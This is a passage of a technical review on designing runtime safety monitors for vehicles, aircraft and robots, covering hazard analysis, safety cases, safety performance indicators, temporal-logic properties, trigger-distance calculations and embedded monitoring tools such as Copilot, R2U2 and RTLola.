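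In the first test, they corrupted the status signal inside the braking controller. The controller braked, but the speed controller received the corrupted signal and kept the throttle open. After four seconds, the distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The monitor at the braking controller detected the fault much earlier. The monitors at the speed controller and on the network did not detect it, because the speed controller had responded correctly to the signal it received and the network had delivered that signal on time.

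The second test simulated an attacker who sent extra messages over the car's network, which delayed the distance and speed data going to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. A monitor at the braking controller later detected its effect by checking whether the car was slowing down whenever the predicted time to a collision was shorter than the time needed to stop.

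In the first test, two monitors that were working correctly missed a fault that a third one caught, which shows that a monitor's location matters. The second test shows that a monitor elsewhere may still catch a fault after its effects have spread, but that leaves less time to respond.

These results come from two simulated scenarios, and the injected faults came from the same analysis that produced the monitors. The tests therefore show that the monitors can detect causes the analysts had identified, but provide little evidence that they can detect others. The tests also measured only detection, so they do not show whether a response would have kept the car at a safe distance.

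### What each method can miss

SMOF's monitors, like the airspace check on the unmanned aircraft, check whether the system is approaching a hazardous condition, whatever the cause. The monitors that Gautham and colleagues derive from STPA mostly check for particular causes. These monitors can warn earlier, but they may miss a cause that nobody has listed.

Such an omission can be serious. For the A330, Airbus had listed only one cause, two units failing at once, and monitors designed around that cause would not have caught repeated spikes from a single unit.

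Watching for causes may also produce more unnecessary alarms, because a late message is dangerous when the car is about to hit something but may be harmless on an empty road. However, a monitor that watches only the distance ahead could act too late if it also received the delayed network data. Using both approaches is therefore stronger than using either alone, provided the monitors do not all depend on the same data.

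HAZOP-UML is designed to cover hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, not general machine hazards such as electric shock, which engineers address through existing standards. Guiochet also notes that the diagrams do not explicitly include environmental conditions, such as poor light, which might change both the deviations and their consequences. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how to address this kind of omission by deriving a vehicle's monitoring rules from an analysis of each hazard in a particular operating mode and environment.

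Some evidence suggests that HAZOP-UML finds more hazards than a less structured analysis. For the robot that helps patients stand, HAZOP-UML found every hazard that a workshop of experts had identified, as well as some new ones, including that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. However, this only compared two analyses, and both could have missed the same hazard.

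STPA examines interactions between controllers more directly, but analysts can overlook a controller or a command when they draw the control structure. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items STPA produces can grow exponentially, which makes a complete analysis hard to finish.

### Automating the analysis

Hazard analysis involves so much repetitive work that researchers have tried using large language models (LLMs) for it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, one of its commands and one of the four types of unsafe control action. The LLM must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

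This prevents the LLM from skipping a combination, but the LLM also writes the list of controllers and commands, which has no such slots to fill. If it omits a controller, the analysis will not cover that controller's commands. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that such tools can cite nonexistent safety standards or produce constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", which a monitor cannot check.

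*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of LLMs on this kind of work. It uses 3,000 hazard analyses that certified safety engineers wrote for car industry projects, all concerning a car that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a description of each driving situation and asked them to identify the hazard and rate its risk.

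The models were good at identifying who was at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation, where the best score was 0.2 out of 1. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out critical details of the situation. This is a serious weakness for designing a monitor, because those details determine when a command is unsafe and so what the monitor should check.

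The models also did poorly at assigning the risk levels in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The best score was 0.261, on a measure where 1 is perfect and each risk level counts equally. When prompted to write out their reasoning, the models placed 41.0% of safety-critical cases in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, up from 14.9%. An engineer who relied on those ratings might leave a hazard without a monitor. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are more useful for exploring hazards and drafting documents than for assessing risk on their own.

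Other researchers use LLMs for the whole process of turning a written description into a monitor. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not be mixed, into specifications that a monitor can check against each action a robot proposes. The monitor then allows the action, modifies it or blocks it. Because the rules already exist, the LLM has to translate them but not discover the hazards.

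Robots that take open-ended instructions are harder to analyse in advance. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that earlier LLM methods fail for these robots because they start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift". One alternative is to analyse each instruction when it arrives. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), an LLM looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the environment and the user's circumstances. It must flag anything unknown about the user rather than assume it is safe. If the task passes the safety checks, the system produces conditions for a monitor to enforce while the robot works. This adapts the analysis to the task but gives experts little opportunity to review the hazards before the robot acts.

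*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends checking every automatically generated monitor against the property it came from before engineers rely on it. This check can catch errors in translating the property into a monitor, but not hazards missing from the original analysis.

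## How does a safety case show what to monitor?

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, and a safety case gives the reasons for believing it will not. If one of those reasons proves false in service, the system may be less safe than its operators think, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers can therefore use the safety case to decide what to check while the system runs.

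Rushby gives this idea a logical form. He suggests writing the steps of a safety argument as theorems:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

S is the design, R is the requirement it must satisfy, and A₁ to Aₙ are assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from everything on its left. For the train with the wrong wheel diameter, S is the speed controller and R is the claim that the train never takes a curve too fast. One assumption is that the wheels have the diameter entered in the software. If they do not, the train can take a curve too fast even though the proof is correct.

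Writing the argument this way makes engineers state their assumptions. They can then ask what evidence supports each one, what could make it false and what would happen if it were. They can build monitors for some of these assumptions. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software. Some violations would come from oversights, and others from later changes in the software's surroundings.

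A false assumption is not always dangerous. The train with the wrong wheel diameter is safe on a straight track. The response to a violated assumption can therefore range from recording the violation to starting a recovery at once.

### Assumptions, anomalies and safety claims

Rushby names three sources of properties to monitor, the first of which is assumptions. A monitor cannot check every assumption. For example, many systems assume that no more than a certain number of sensors have failed, but a computer often cannot tell which sensors are faulty.

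The second source is anomalies, which are departures from the system's usual behaviour. The method comes from computer security, where a virus can be detected by the changes it makes to a program's behaviour. Security engineers often work out normal behaviour by analysing the program's code, but Rushby proposes using test runs, because a design flaw is already in the code and its effects would count as normal. Testers of critical software fix the faults they see, so the final test runs should show correct behaviour. A tool such as Daikon can extract conditions that held in every test, and a monitor can check them in service. An alarm may mean an error or only a situation that nobody tested. If an untested situation is more likely, Rushby recommends recording it for later investigation.

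The third source is the claims about safety. Rushby recommends monitoring those closer to the top of the argument, which concern the safety of the whole system, and expects little benefit from monitoring the requirements for each piece of software. Developers of flight-critical software already test it rigorously against its low-level requirements, so a monitor would seldom find a violation. Serious problems can also arise while every unit meets its requirements, as happened with the A330's flight control computers.

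Alarms from these sources need different responses. A violated assumption or an anomaly gives an early but uncertain warning. A violated safety claim is a more definite sign of trouble but leaves less time to act.

### From an argument to a trigger

Rushby describes where to look but not how to search a large safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy provide a procedure, which they illustrate with a self-driving car. The car's object detector, a machine-learned component, must satisfy a safety requirement called SR1. One branch of the argument relies on test results, and another on how the developers designed and built the detector.

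The procedure has three steps:

1. Engineers go through every element of the argument, including its evidence and assumptions, and ask what event in operation could defeat it. They write each answer as a challenge, a statement that would become true if the event occurred.
2. They name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge.
3. They define a monitor, which is what to observe, a criterion for judging the observations, and a trigger, which is the threshold or event that calls for a response.

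The example has nine items of counter-evidence. The table shows four of them.

| Challenge | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse in operation than SR1 requires | Missed pedestrian detections across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | The rate is more than 10% above the rate in testing |
| The detector has changed since deployment | Software version | Any change to the detection software | An unapproved version is running |
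| Operating conditions differ from those predicted | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features | Images fall outside the range of the test images |
| The detector no longer receives lidar data | Lidar health | Availability of the lidar | The lidar provides no output to the detector |

The 10% threshold in the first row includes a margin. In testing, the detector performed comfortably better than SR1 required, so a rate 10% worse would still satisfy SR1. Engineers would learn that the detector was not performing as claimed in the safety case, and would have time to investigate before the car violated SR1.

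This trigger needs data from many cars. Suppose the detector missed one pedestrian per 1,000 miles in testing and is no worse in service. A single car would still miss two or more pedestrians in about a quarter of 1,000-mile periods by chance. To distinguish a 10% increase from chance, the operator would need about 400,000 miles of data. Over that distance, the expected number of misses would be 400, with a typical random variation of 20, and a 10% increase would add 40. The operator also needs an independent way to count misses, such as a second sensor or video that people review, because the detector's own records do not include the pedestrians it missed.

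The software version is much easier to check. The safety case claims that the developers followed a rigorous process, but that claim applies only to the software they assessed, so the evidence doesn't cover a car running a different version. The unapproved version may work perfectly, so the trigger should lead to an investigation of what changed.

Because each monitor corresponds to an element of the argument, engineers can explain why they need it, and reviewers can look for claims that have no monitor. Engineers may still fail to think of a challenge, and if the original argument omits something important, no element will prompt them to consider it.

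### Responding to a trigger

If the rate of missed pedestrians crosses the threshold, engineers carry out an impact assessment to find the cause and the parts of the safety case it affects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several possibilities. The tests may have been unrepresentative, the cars may be operating in unexpected conditions, or another subsystem may be performing badly. The problem may affect only one region, or the engineers may have set the trigger wrongly.

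The engineers must then either rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. They might argue that the risk is still tolerable because the car has other ways of detecting pedestrians and there have been no significant incidents. They might also argue that the misses occurred in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. They add any rebuttal to the safety argument so that later reviewers can examine it.

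Such rebuttals need care. When the A330's air data unit produced spikes in 2006, the event also looked isolated, but the same unit failed again near Learmonth two years later.

If the engineers have no rebuttal, they restrict the cars' use while they look for a remedy. They might lower the maximum speed, keep the cars out of certain environments or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. They also state the restriction at the top of the safety case, and update the case again once they resolve the problem.

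This process needs an organisation that collects the information and is responsible for acting on it. For self-driving cars, the information may be spread among manufacturers, fleet owners, garages and private owners, sometimes in different countries.

### Checking the case and masking the hazard

The process protects people whom the fleet would encounter later, but not the pedestrian whom the car has just failed to detect. It may take weeks to accumulate enough misses to reach the trigger, and longer to investigate them. A monitor that masks the hazard has to make the car brake for that pedestrian.

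*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "safety monitoring", which observes risks in the driving environment so that the car can adapt immediately, from "safety performance monitoring", which evaluates over a longer period whether safety measures work.

Most of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's examples belong to the second group, although some could serve both purposes. For instance, if the lidar fails, the car could slow down immediately and report the failure to the operator.

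A safety case can also provide checks that run while the system is operating. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) considers two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second. The safe distance between them is the second truck's stopping distance minus the first truck's braking distance. It changes with speed, road surface and the quality of the wireless link. At 80 kilometres per hour, each extra tenth of a second in the second truck's reaction time adds more than two metres.

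Reich and colleagues have engineers prepare conditional certificates, which list what a truck can guarantee and what it needs from the other truck and the surroundings. The trucks check these conditions while driving and adapt when they change, so the conditions in the safety argument become part of the system's control. If engineers assumed the worst possible value for everything in the safety case, the trucks might have to stay too far apart to save fuel.

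Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a check's purpose can depend on the level of the claim. A monitor for a critical claim, such as that a self-driving car will not collide with pedestrians, has to intervene. A lesser claim might be that the car leaves a one-metre buffer around them. Frequent violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty or faulty, while frequent violations across the fleet may mean that the design or the safety case is deficient.

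The monitor in Bloomfield and colleagues' footnote has to intervene because it is meant to mask a hazard. Checks on lesser claims are more useful for finding the next flaw.

### Safety performance indicators

Runtime checks of lesser claims are called safety performance indicators (SPIs). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use them. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an SPI consists of a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. The missed-pedestrian monitor has all three. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives smooth cornering as an example of a measurement that is usually not an SPI, because it concerns comfort rather than safety.

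Lagging indicators count events such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as how often a single sensor misses a pedestrian, are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Under the standard, a measurement on the wrong side of the threshold means the claim is false. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set their 10% trigger to fire earlier, while the detector still satisfies SR1. In either case, a measurement on the right side does not prove the claim. For example, a monitor that counted only misses would record no errors for a detector that found every pedestrian but estimated their distances incorrectly.

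Ratiu and colleagues point out that developers who rely on SPIs are themselves arguing that they have chosen enough indicators, that they will collect and analyse violations in time, and that their response will work. They apply Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method to this argument and find several challenges. In a large safety case, only some claims can have indicators. A leading indicator may not leave enough time to prevent a loss, and engineers may not find out why it crossed its threshold.

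Their remedy is to add "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the indicators work. One detects losses that occurred without any warning from a lower-level indicator. Another detects when an indicator is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violations, which suggests that they cannot keep up. A third detects violations that continue after a response. The first can reveal a gap in the indicators only after a loss, so it does not solve the problem of choosing the right indicators in advance.

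Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a safety case's critical claims should be strong enough that no new information would overturn them, while SPIs measure lesser claims. Planning to monitor for failures of the lesser claims therefore doesn't imply that the safety case is weak. If a problem with a lesser claim spreads to a critical one, however, the safety case was deficient to begin with.

### Monitoring confidence

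A trigger gives a yes-or-no answer, but a monitor often cannot be certain whether an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose monitors that estimate the probability that it does. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. Formal verification shows that the vehicle will succeed if certain assumptions hold, including these six:

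- A1: the vehicle is in a state that the verification covered;
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts;
- A3: its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is accurate enough;
- A4: its estimates of the pipeline's distance and direction are accurate enough;
- A5: it does not miss any obstacles;
- A6: it does not detect obstacles that are not there.

The vehicle does not need all six at once. If it has detected no obstacle, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. If it has detected one, A5 is irrelevant. The guarantee therefore holds under this condition:

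(no obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". (The formula printed in the paper exchanges A5 and A6, which contradicts the explanation before it.)

Leaving out irrelevant assumptions makes the estimate more useful. If the monitors give each assumption a probability of 0.95 and the assumptions are independent, the probability that all six hold is about 0.74, compared with about 0.81 for the four relevant ones. In practice, the assumptions are often dependent. For example, a murky sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance. Depending on how the four relevant assumptions are related, the probability that all four hold could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore plan to model these relationships.

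The result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because the vehicle may succeed even when an assumption fails. The bound is valid only if the engineers have identified every assumption that could fail and the monitors' probabilities are accurate. Ruchkin and colleagues do not specify how the vehicle should respond when confidence falls.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update confidence in the safety case from SPIs. They divide an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, the three values are:

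- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2);
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2);
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

One example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 that it performs well. In operation, the monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones in a frame.

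Simply adding one violation and nine good frames to the earlier observations would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555, which Herd and Heinemann consider too slow for a safety warning. Their rule therefore also moves some of the belief to disbelief immediately after adding the new evidence. In simulation, belief dropped when violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards. This makes the warning more visible, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability estimate. The test also relied on the simulator for the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have.

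Some assumptions are failure rates, which engineers often take from handbooks. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat propose comparing these with the rates observed in service. For each critical component, engineers calculate the highest failure rate that the system can tolerate. They record it in a "safety contract" that identifies which part of the safety case to revisit if the component fails more often than that.

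In the example of an automated factory vehicle, the control system has an assumed failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ and a limit of 3.41 × 10⁻¹². If these are failures per hour, even a component at the limit would fail only once in about 290 billion hours. No realistic fleet could confirm such a rate, although a single failure would be a strong reason to doubt it. Comparing observed failures with these rates is more informative for components that fail more often.

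### Defeater Cards

Years may pass between the moment when someone raises a doubt and the moment when it matters, and the people who understood it may have left. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. The form is organised around six questions:

- What part of the safety case does the defeater challenge?
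- Why does it matter, and what assumptions lie behind it?
- Who identified it, and with what expertise or tools?
- When does it arise, and what event triggers it?
- Where in the system, and in what conditions, does it apply?
- How will engineers monitor or mitigate it, and what risk will remain?

The answers to "when", "where" and "how" could help an engineer design a monitor. One example card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case includes the assumption that combining them makes detection more reliable. But in glare or partial cloud, the sensors can give conflicting readings, and the drone then switches between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card records this in 15 of 100 test missions.

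The card's entry under "Monitoring & Mitigation" is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This is a mitigation, and the entry specifies no monitor, criterion or trigger. A completed card can therefore leave out what Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table requires, so engineers would benefit from using the card and the table together.

Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many minor doubts and omit serious ones to make a safety case look well tested. They present two case studies and twelve further cards, but have not yet studied how other engineers use the form.

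### Evidence from later case studies

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated their method only on a simplified example. They planned to have independent engineers carry out case studies and to evaluate the resulting monitors in operation. Two years later, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of safety cases that change during operation were still scarce.

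The closest later study is by Laxman and colleagues, who derived indicators for a system that drives a car through roadworks. Experts rated the five lowest-level claims in the safety case, and the researchers looked for defeaters only in the three whose uncertainty exceeded 0.2. Those three claims led to four SPIs. One measures how often the car detects an object too late to avoid a collision.

This takes less work than challenging every element, but it depends heavily on the experts. Under the study's formulas, the uncertainty of a lowest-level claim is 1 minus the expert's stated confidence, so if an expert is confident but wrong about a claim, that claim would receive no monitor. Laxman and colleagues left collecting field data to future work, so the study does not show whether the four indicators give useful warnings.

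Researchers at York, including Hawkins, have also worked with a safety case that others wrote for a real system, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. In *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2025) mark the points where the design argument depends on what happens in operation. At each point, the operators must supply their own argument and evidence.

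One such point concerns a block that absorbs the collider's particle beam and must cool down between experiments. Fenn and colleagues imagine that operators at first wait for a set time. Records then show that experiments are starting too early, perhaps because newer operators do not understand the danger or because the block cools more slowly than the designers calculated. So the engineers measure the block's temperature and add an automatic control that prevents experiments from starting while the block is too hot.

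The published safety case suggests that CERN may have made such a change, but Fenn and colleagues invented the reasons for it. Their scenario shows how the two purposes of monitoring can complement each other. Over time, the records show that an assumption in the safety case is false, and the new temperature control then masks the hazard each time it arises.

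## How does a monitor recognise a hazardous condition in time?

A monitor has to check a property from a hazard analysis or safety case against data that arrive one reading at a time, and detect any violation early enough for a response to work. Runtime verification provides exact ways to write and check such properties. How early the monitor must detect a violation depends on the system's speed, sensors and brakes, so engineers have to work out the timing for each system.

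### Traces, properties and verdicts

A monitor receives a trace, which is a sequence of observations in order of time. Each observation records which basic statements are true at that moment, such as "the drone is outside its permitted area". Engineers usually write the property in a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main ones:

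- □*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
- ○*p* means that *p* is true at the next step.
- *p* U *q* means that *q* becomes true now or later, and that *p* is true at every step until then.

Some variants of LTL add time limits. For example, ◇[0,2] *p* means that *p* is true at some step between now and two steps from now.

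Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Two Ways to See the Future*, use the example of a drone with a geofence, a virtual boundary around the area where it may fly. If the drone leaves the area, it must return within two seconds. With one observation per second, the rule is:

□(outside → ◇[0,2] ¬outside)

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The table shows how a monitor would check the rule on a short flight.

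| Time (s) | Observation | Result of the check | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inside | Nothing is due | Not yet known |
| 1 | Outside | The drone must be inside by time 3 | Not yet known |
| 2 | Outside | It must also be inside at some point by time 4 | Not yet known |
| 3 | Inside | The drone has met both deadlines | Not yet known |
| 4 | Outside | It must be inside by time 6 | Not yet known |
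| 5 | Outside | It must also be inside at some point by time 7 | Not yet known |
| 6 | Outside | The drone has missed the deadline set at time 4 | Violated |

Nothing the drone does later can change the last verdict. At time 3 the verdict is still "not yet known" rather than "satisfied", because the rule applies to the whole future and the drone may leave again. A monitor can return "satisfied" for a property that a single event can satisfy, such as ◇(altitude above 10 metres), or for a rule that covers only a fixed period.

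Small differences in a formula can change the verdict, so engineers have to decide which version fits the hazard. The version that Baumeister and colleagues tested raises an alarm if the drone is outside at one moment and outside exactly two seconds later, even if it came back inside between those moments. On the flight in the table, that version would raise an alarm at time 4, because the drone was outside at times 2 and 4.

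### Why a property needs a deadline

Monitoring is limited to safety properties because a monitor has observed only the beginning of a trace. That beginning may contain the bad event that violates a safety property, but it can't rule out that the good event required by a liveness property will happen later. For example, a monitor can confirm that a drone has landed, but if the drone is still flying, it can't confirm that the drone will never land.

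For some properties, a monitor can never reach a final verdict of either kind. One is □(request → ◇reply), which means every request eventually gets a reply. An unanswered request might still get a reply later, and even if the system has answered every request so far, it might not answer the next.

Other properties combine safety and liveness. Baumeister and colleagues give the rule that after each takeoff, a drone must reach a valid flight altitude before it takes off again:

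□(takeoff → ○(¬takeoff U altitude reached))

If the drone lands without reaching the required altitude and then takes off again, the monitor can report a violation. If it hovers too low indefinitely, the verdict stays "not yet known". Engineers can solve this by adding a deadline, such as requiring the drone to reach the altitude within 30 seconds of takeoff. The rule is then a safety property, and the bad event is that 30 seconds pass without the drone reaching the altitude.

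The deadline also determines when the monitor can raise the alarm. A drone that leaves its geofence at 10 metres per second and keeps going will be 20 metres outside when the two-second deadline expires. If there is a building 15 metres beyond the boundary, the monitor will detect the violation correctly but too late. Engineers therefore have to set the deadline according to how soon harm could occur.

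### Working out the trigger distance

Suppose that a vehicle limited to 2 metres per second (m/s) must not hit an obstacle, and that its brakes slow it at 4 m/s². The monitor needs up to 0.15 seconds to confirm that the obstacle is too close, and the brakes need another 0.15 seconds to act. During those 0.3 seconds the vehicle continues at full speed. The distance it needs is:

*d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*²/2*a*

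Here *v* is the speed, *t*₁ the monitor's confirmation time, *t*₂ the brake delay and *a* the deceleration. The vehicle travels 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking. The trigger must therefore lie at least 1.1 metres from the obstacle.

This distance is correct only if each number is a worst case. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles and the total rises to 1.6 metres. At 4 m/s on a dry floor, the vehicle would need 3.2 metres, so the calculation also depends on something enforcing the speed limit. If the sensor can overestimate the distance to the obstacle by 0.1 metres, engineers have to add that too. A moving obstacle, such as a person walking towards the vehicle, needs a further allowance.

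### Confirmation time and false alarms

Engineers usually make the monitor wait for confirmation because sensors sometimes give false readings, although acting on a single reading would shorten the trigger distance. In the example, the confirmation time of 0.15 seconds could come from a sensor that takes 20 readings per second and a rule that three readings in a row must show the obstacle too close. In the worst case, the vehicle crosses the trigger distance just after a reading, so the third reading comes 0.15 seconds later.

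Suppose one reading in a hundred falsely shows an obstacle, and these errors are independent. The table shows the effect of requiring more readings.

| Readings required in a row | Longest confirmation time | Trigger distance | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.9 m | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 1.1 m | About 14 hours |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.3 m | About 16 years |

In this example, an extra 20 centimetres greatly reduces false alarms. But real errors are often not independent. A reflection from a shiny surface may last a second or more, so waiting for two more readings would not filter it out.

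A longer confirmation time requires a larger trigger distance, which makes the vehicle stop for objects that it would have passed safely. If the sensor misses a real obstacle in one reading out of ten, the chance that three readings in a row all show it is only 73%. If any of the three misses it, the count starts again and the vehicle needs more than 1.1 metres.

The aviation industry has guidance on this trade-off. SAE International's *Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development in Complex Flight Control* (ARP 6539, published in 2017 and reaffirmed in 2022) sets out a process for checking monitors in aircraft control systems. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, describes an analysis of the monitor's performance as the core of this process. The monitor should be robust to nuisance trips, which are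 false interventions, and its design should allow time to confirm a fault and time to react, which are the two delays of 0.15 seconds in the vehicle example.

### Evidence from flight control monitors

A project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency tested how hard it is to satisfy both demands. It studied monitors meant to catch mistakes in the requirements for flight control laws, the rules by which an aircraft's computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The project assumed that all sensor data were correct, so it did not cover the false readings that made the Airbus A330 dive near Learmonth.

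Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024), in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, combined 24 simple checks and tested them on a simulated regional jet. They ran 857 simulations with a deliberate failure and 1,348 without one. The checks detected 17 of the 26 types of failure every time. The checks performed worst on a failure that wrongly activated the protection against extreme pitch angles, detecting it in only 37.5% of tests.

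Hübener and colleagues added confirmation times to some of the checks to reduce false alarms. This made the checks less effective, because they work only while the aircraft is within its normal range of flight, and most of the failures pushed it out of that range before the confirmation time had passed.

False alarms remained a problem despite these changes. One check, which verifies that the aircraft's nose moves in the direction the pilot asked for, gave a false alarm in 15.5% of tests under normal conditions and would be unusable without further work. Several other checks gave false alarms only in violent manoeuvres or gusts. Two of these did so in 22% of tests with a gust so severe that an aircraft should meet one only once in 70,000 flight hours. Each would therefore give about three false alarms per million flight hours, which is within the project's limit of ten but far above its goal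 of 0.1.

Raising the thresholds would reduce these false alarms, but Hübener and colleagues expect it to reduce detection too. They suggest adding a function that recognises severe gusts. Another option is to warn the pilots and let them decide, since they would know whether they had just flown into a gust.

The project's final report, Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024), adds a time limit similar to the trigger distance. It counts an aircraft as recoverable if the monitor detects the failure at least two seconds before the situation becomes catastrophic. Detection rates hardly changed when the researchers applied this limit. But they assumed the two-second figure and did not study the recovery itself.

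### Monitors with limited time and memory

The trigger distance is valid only if the monitor always finishes its calculations on time. The monitor also has to work within a fixed amount of memory, because if it runs out, it may fail just when it is needed.

A monitor with a fixed amount of memory cannot check some simple rules exactly. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives the example of a rule that a system must grant every request within one second. The monitor has to remember when each request arrived, and any number could arrive within a second. Tools that guarantee a fixed amount of memory therefore have to reject such a rule or approximate it. Three tools for embedded systems, Copilot, R2U2 and RTLola, deal with these limits in different ways.

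**Copilot** is NASA's language for writing monitors. Engineers define streams, which are sequences of values such as successive temperature readings, and calculate new streams from them. Copilot accepts a definition only if it depends on a fixed number of past values and no future ones. It then generates a C program.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of five temperatures falls below 18°C. The C program has five memory slots, and each new temperature overwrites the oldest, so its memory use never grows.

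The generated program might still differ from what the engineers wrote. Scott and colleagues therefore built CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove that the two always raise the same alarms for the same inputs. Its development took just under a year and exposed several bugs in Copilot. For example, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

The proof relies on Clang, which compiles the C code, and covers only code that Clang has compiled without major optimisations. By default, it checks only that both versions perform the same operations on decimal numbers in the same order, and does not analyse the results.

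NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked in this way on drones. They warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team combined the proof with randomised tests and measurements as evidence that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits.

**R2U2** (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) comes from Iowa State University. It uses a version of temporal logic in which every operator has a time limit. For each step of the trace, it reports a verdict and the time the verdict applies to. In the geofence example, it would report at time 6 that the drone had broken the rule for time 4.

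Engineers can use the time limits to calculate in advance how many results R2U2 has to store. For each part of a formula, the number is the longest possible wait for the other part, minus its own shortest delay, plus one. In the geofence rule, the monitor can determine immediately whether the drone is outside, but may have to wait two steps to determine whether it has returned. It therefore has to store up to 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 results about whether the drone was outside.

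In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier worked through proofs of R2U2's algorithms by hand and found several errors. Version 3.0 needed two extra memory slots in each queue of results, which masked a mistake in the code that read and wrote them. In 2025 they released a corrected version in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. They also used an automated tool to verify the code for 25 of R2U2's operators.

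The new version can reach some verdicts earlier. For *p* U *q*, it no longer waits for the value of *p* if *q* alone determines the verdict. Like a faster sensor, an earlier verdict helps when a system has little time to react.

R2U2 has the longest record of use of the three. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) lists deployments on NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, on two NASA drones, and in the management software for the Lunar Gateway, a space station designed to orbit the Moon. Iowa State has also used it on a sounding rocket and a small satellite. These deployments show that R2U2 can run on very limited hardware, but not how many hazardous conditions it detected or missed.

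**RTLola** comes from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Like Copilot, it uses streams, but its inputs can arrive at different rates. Before a monitor runs, RTLola calculates from the specification how much memory each stream needs. The version Schwenger describes does not allow rules that need unlimited memory, so engineers have to approximate them.

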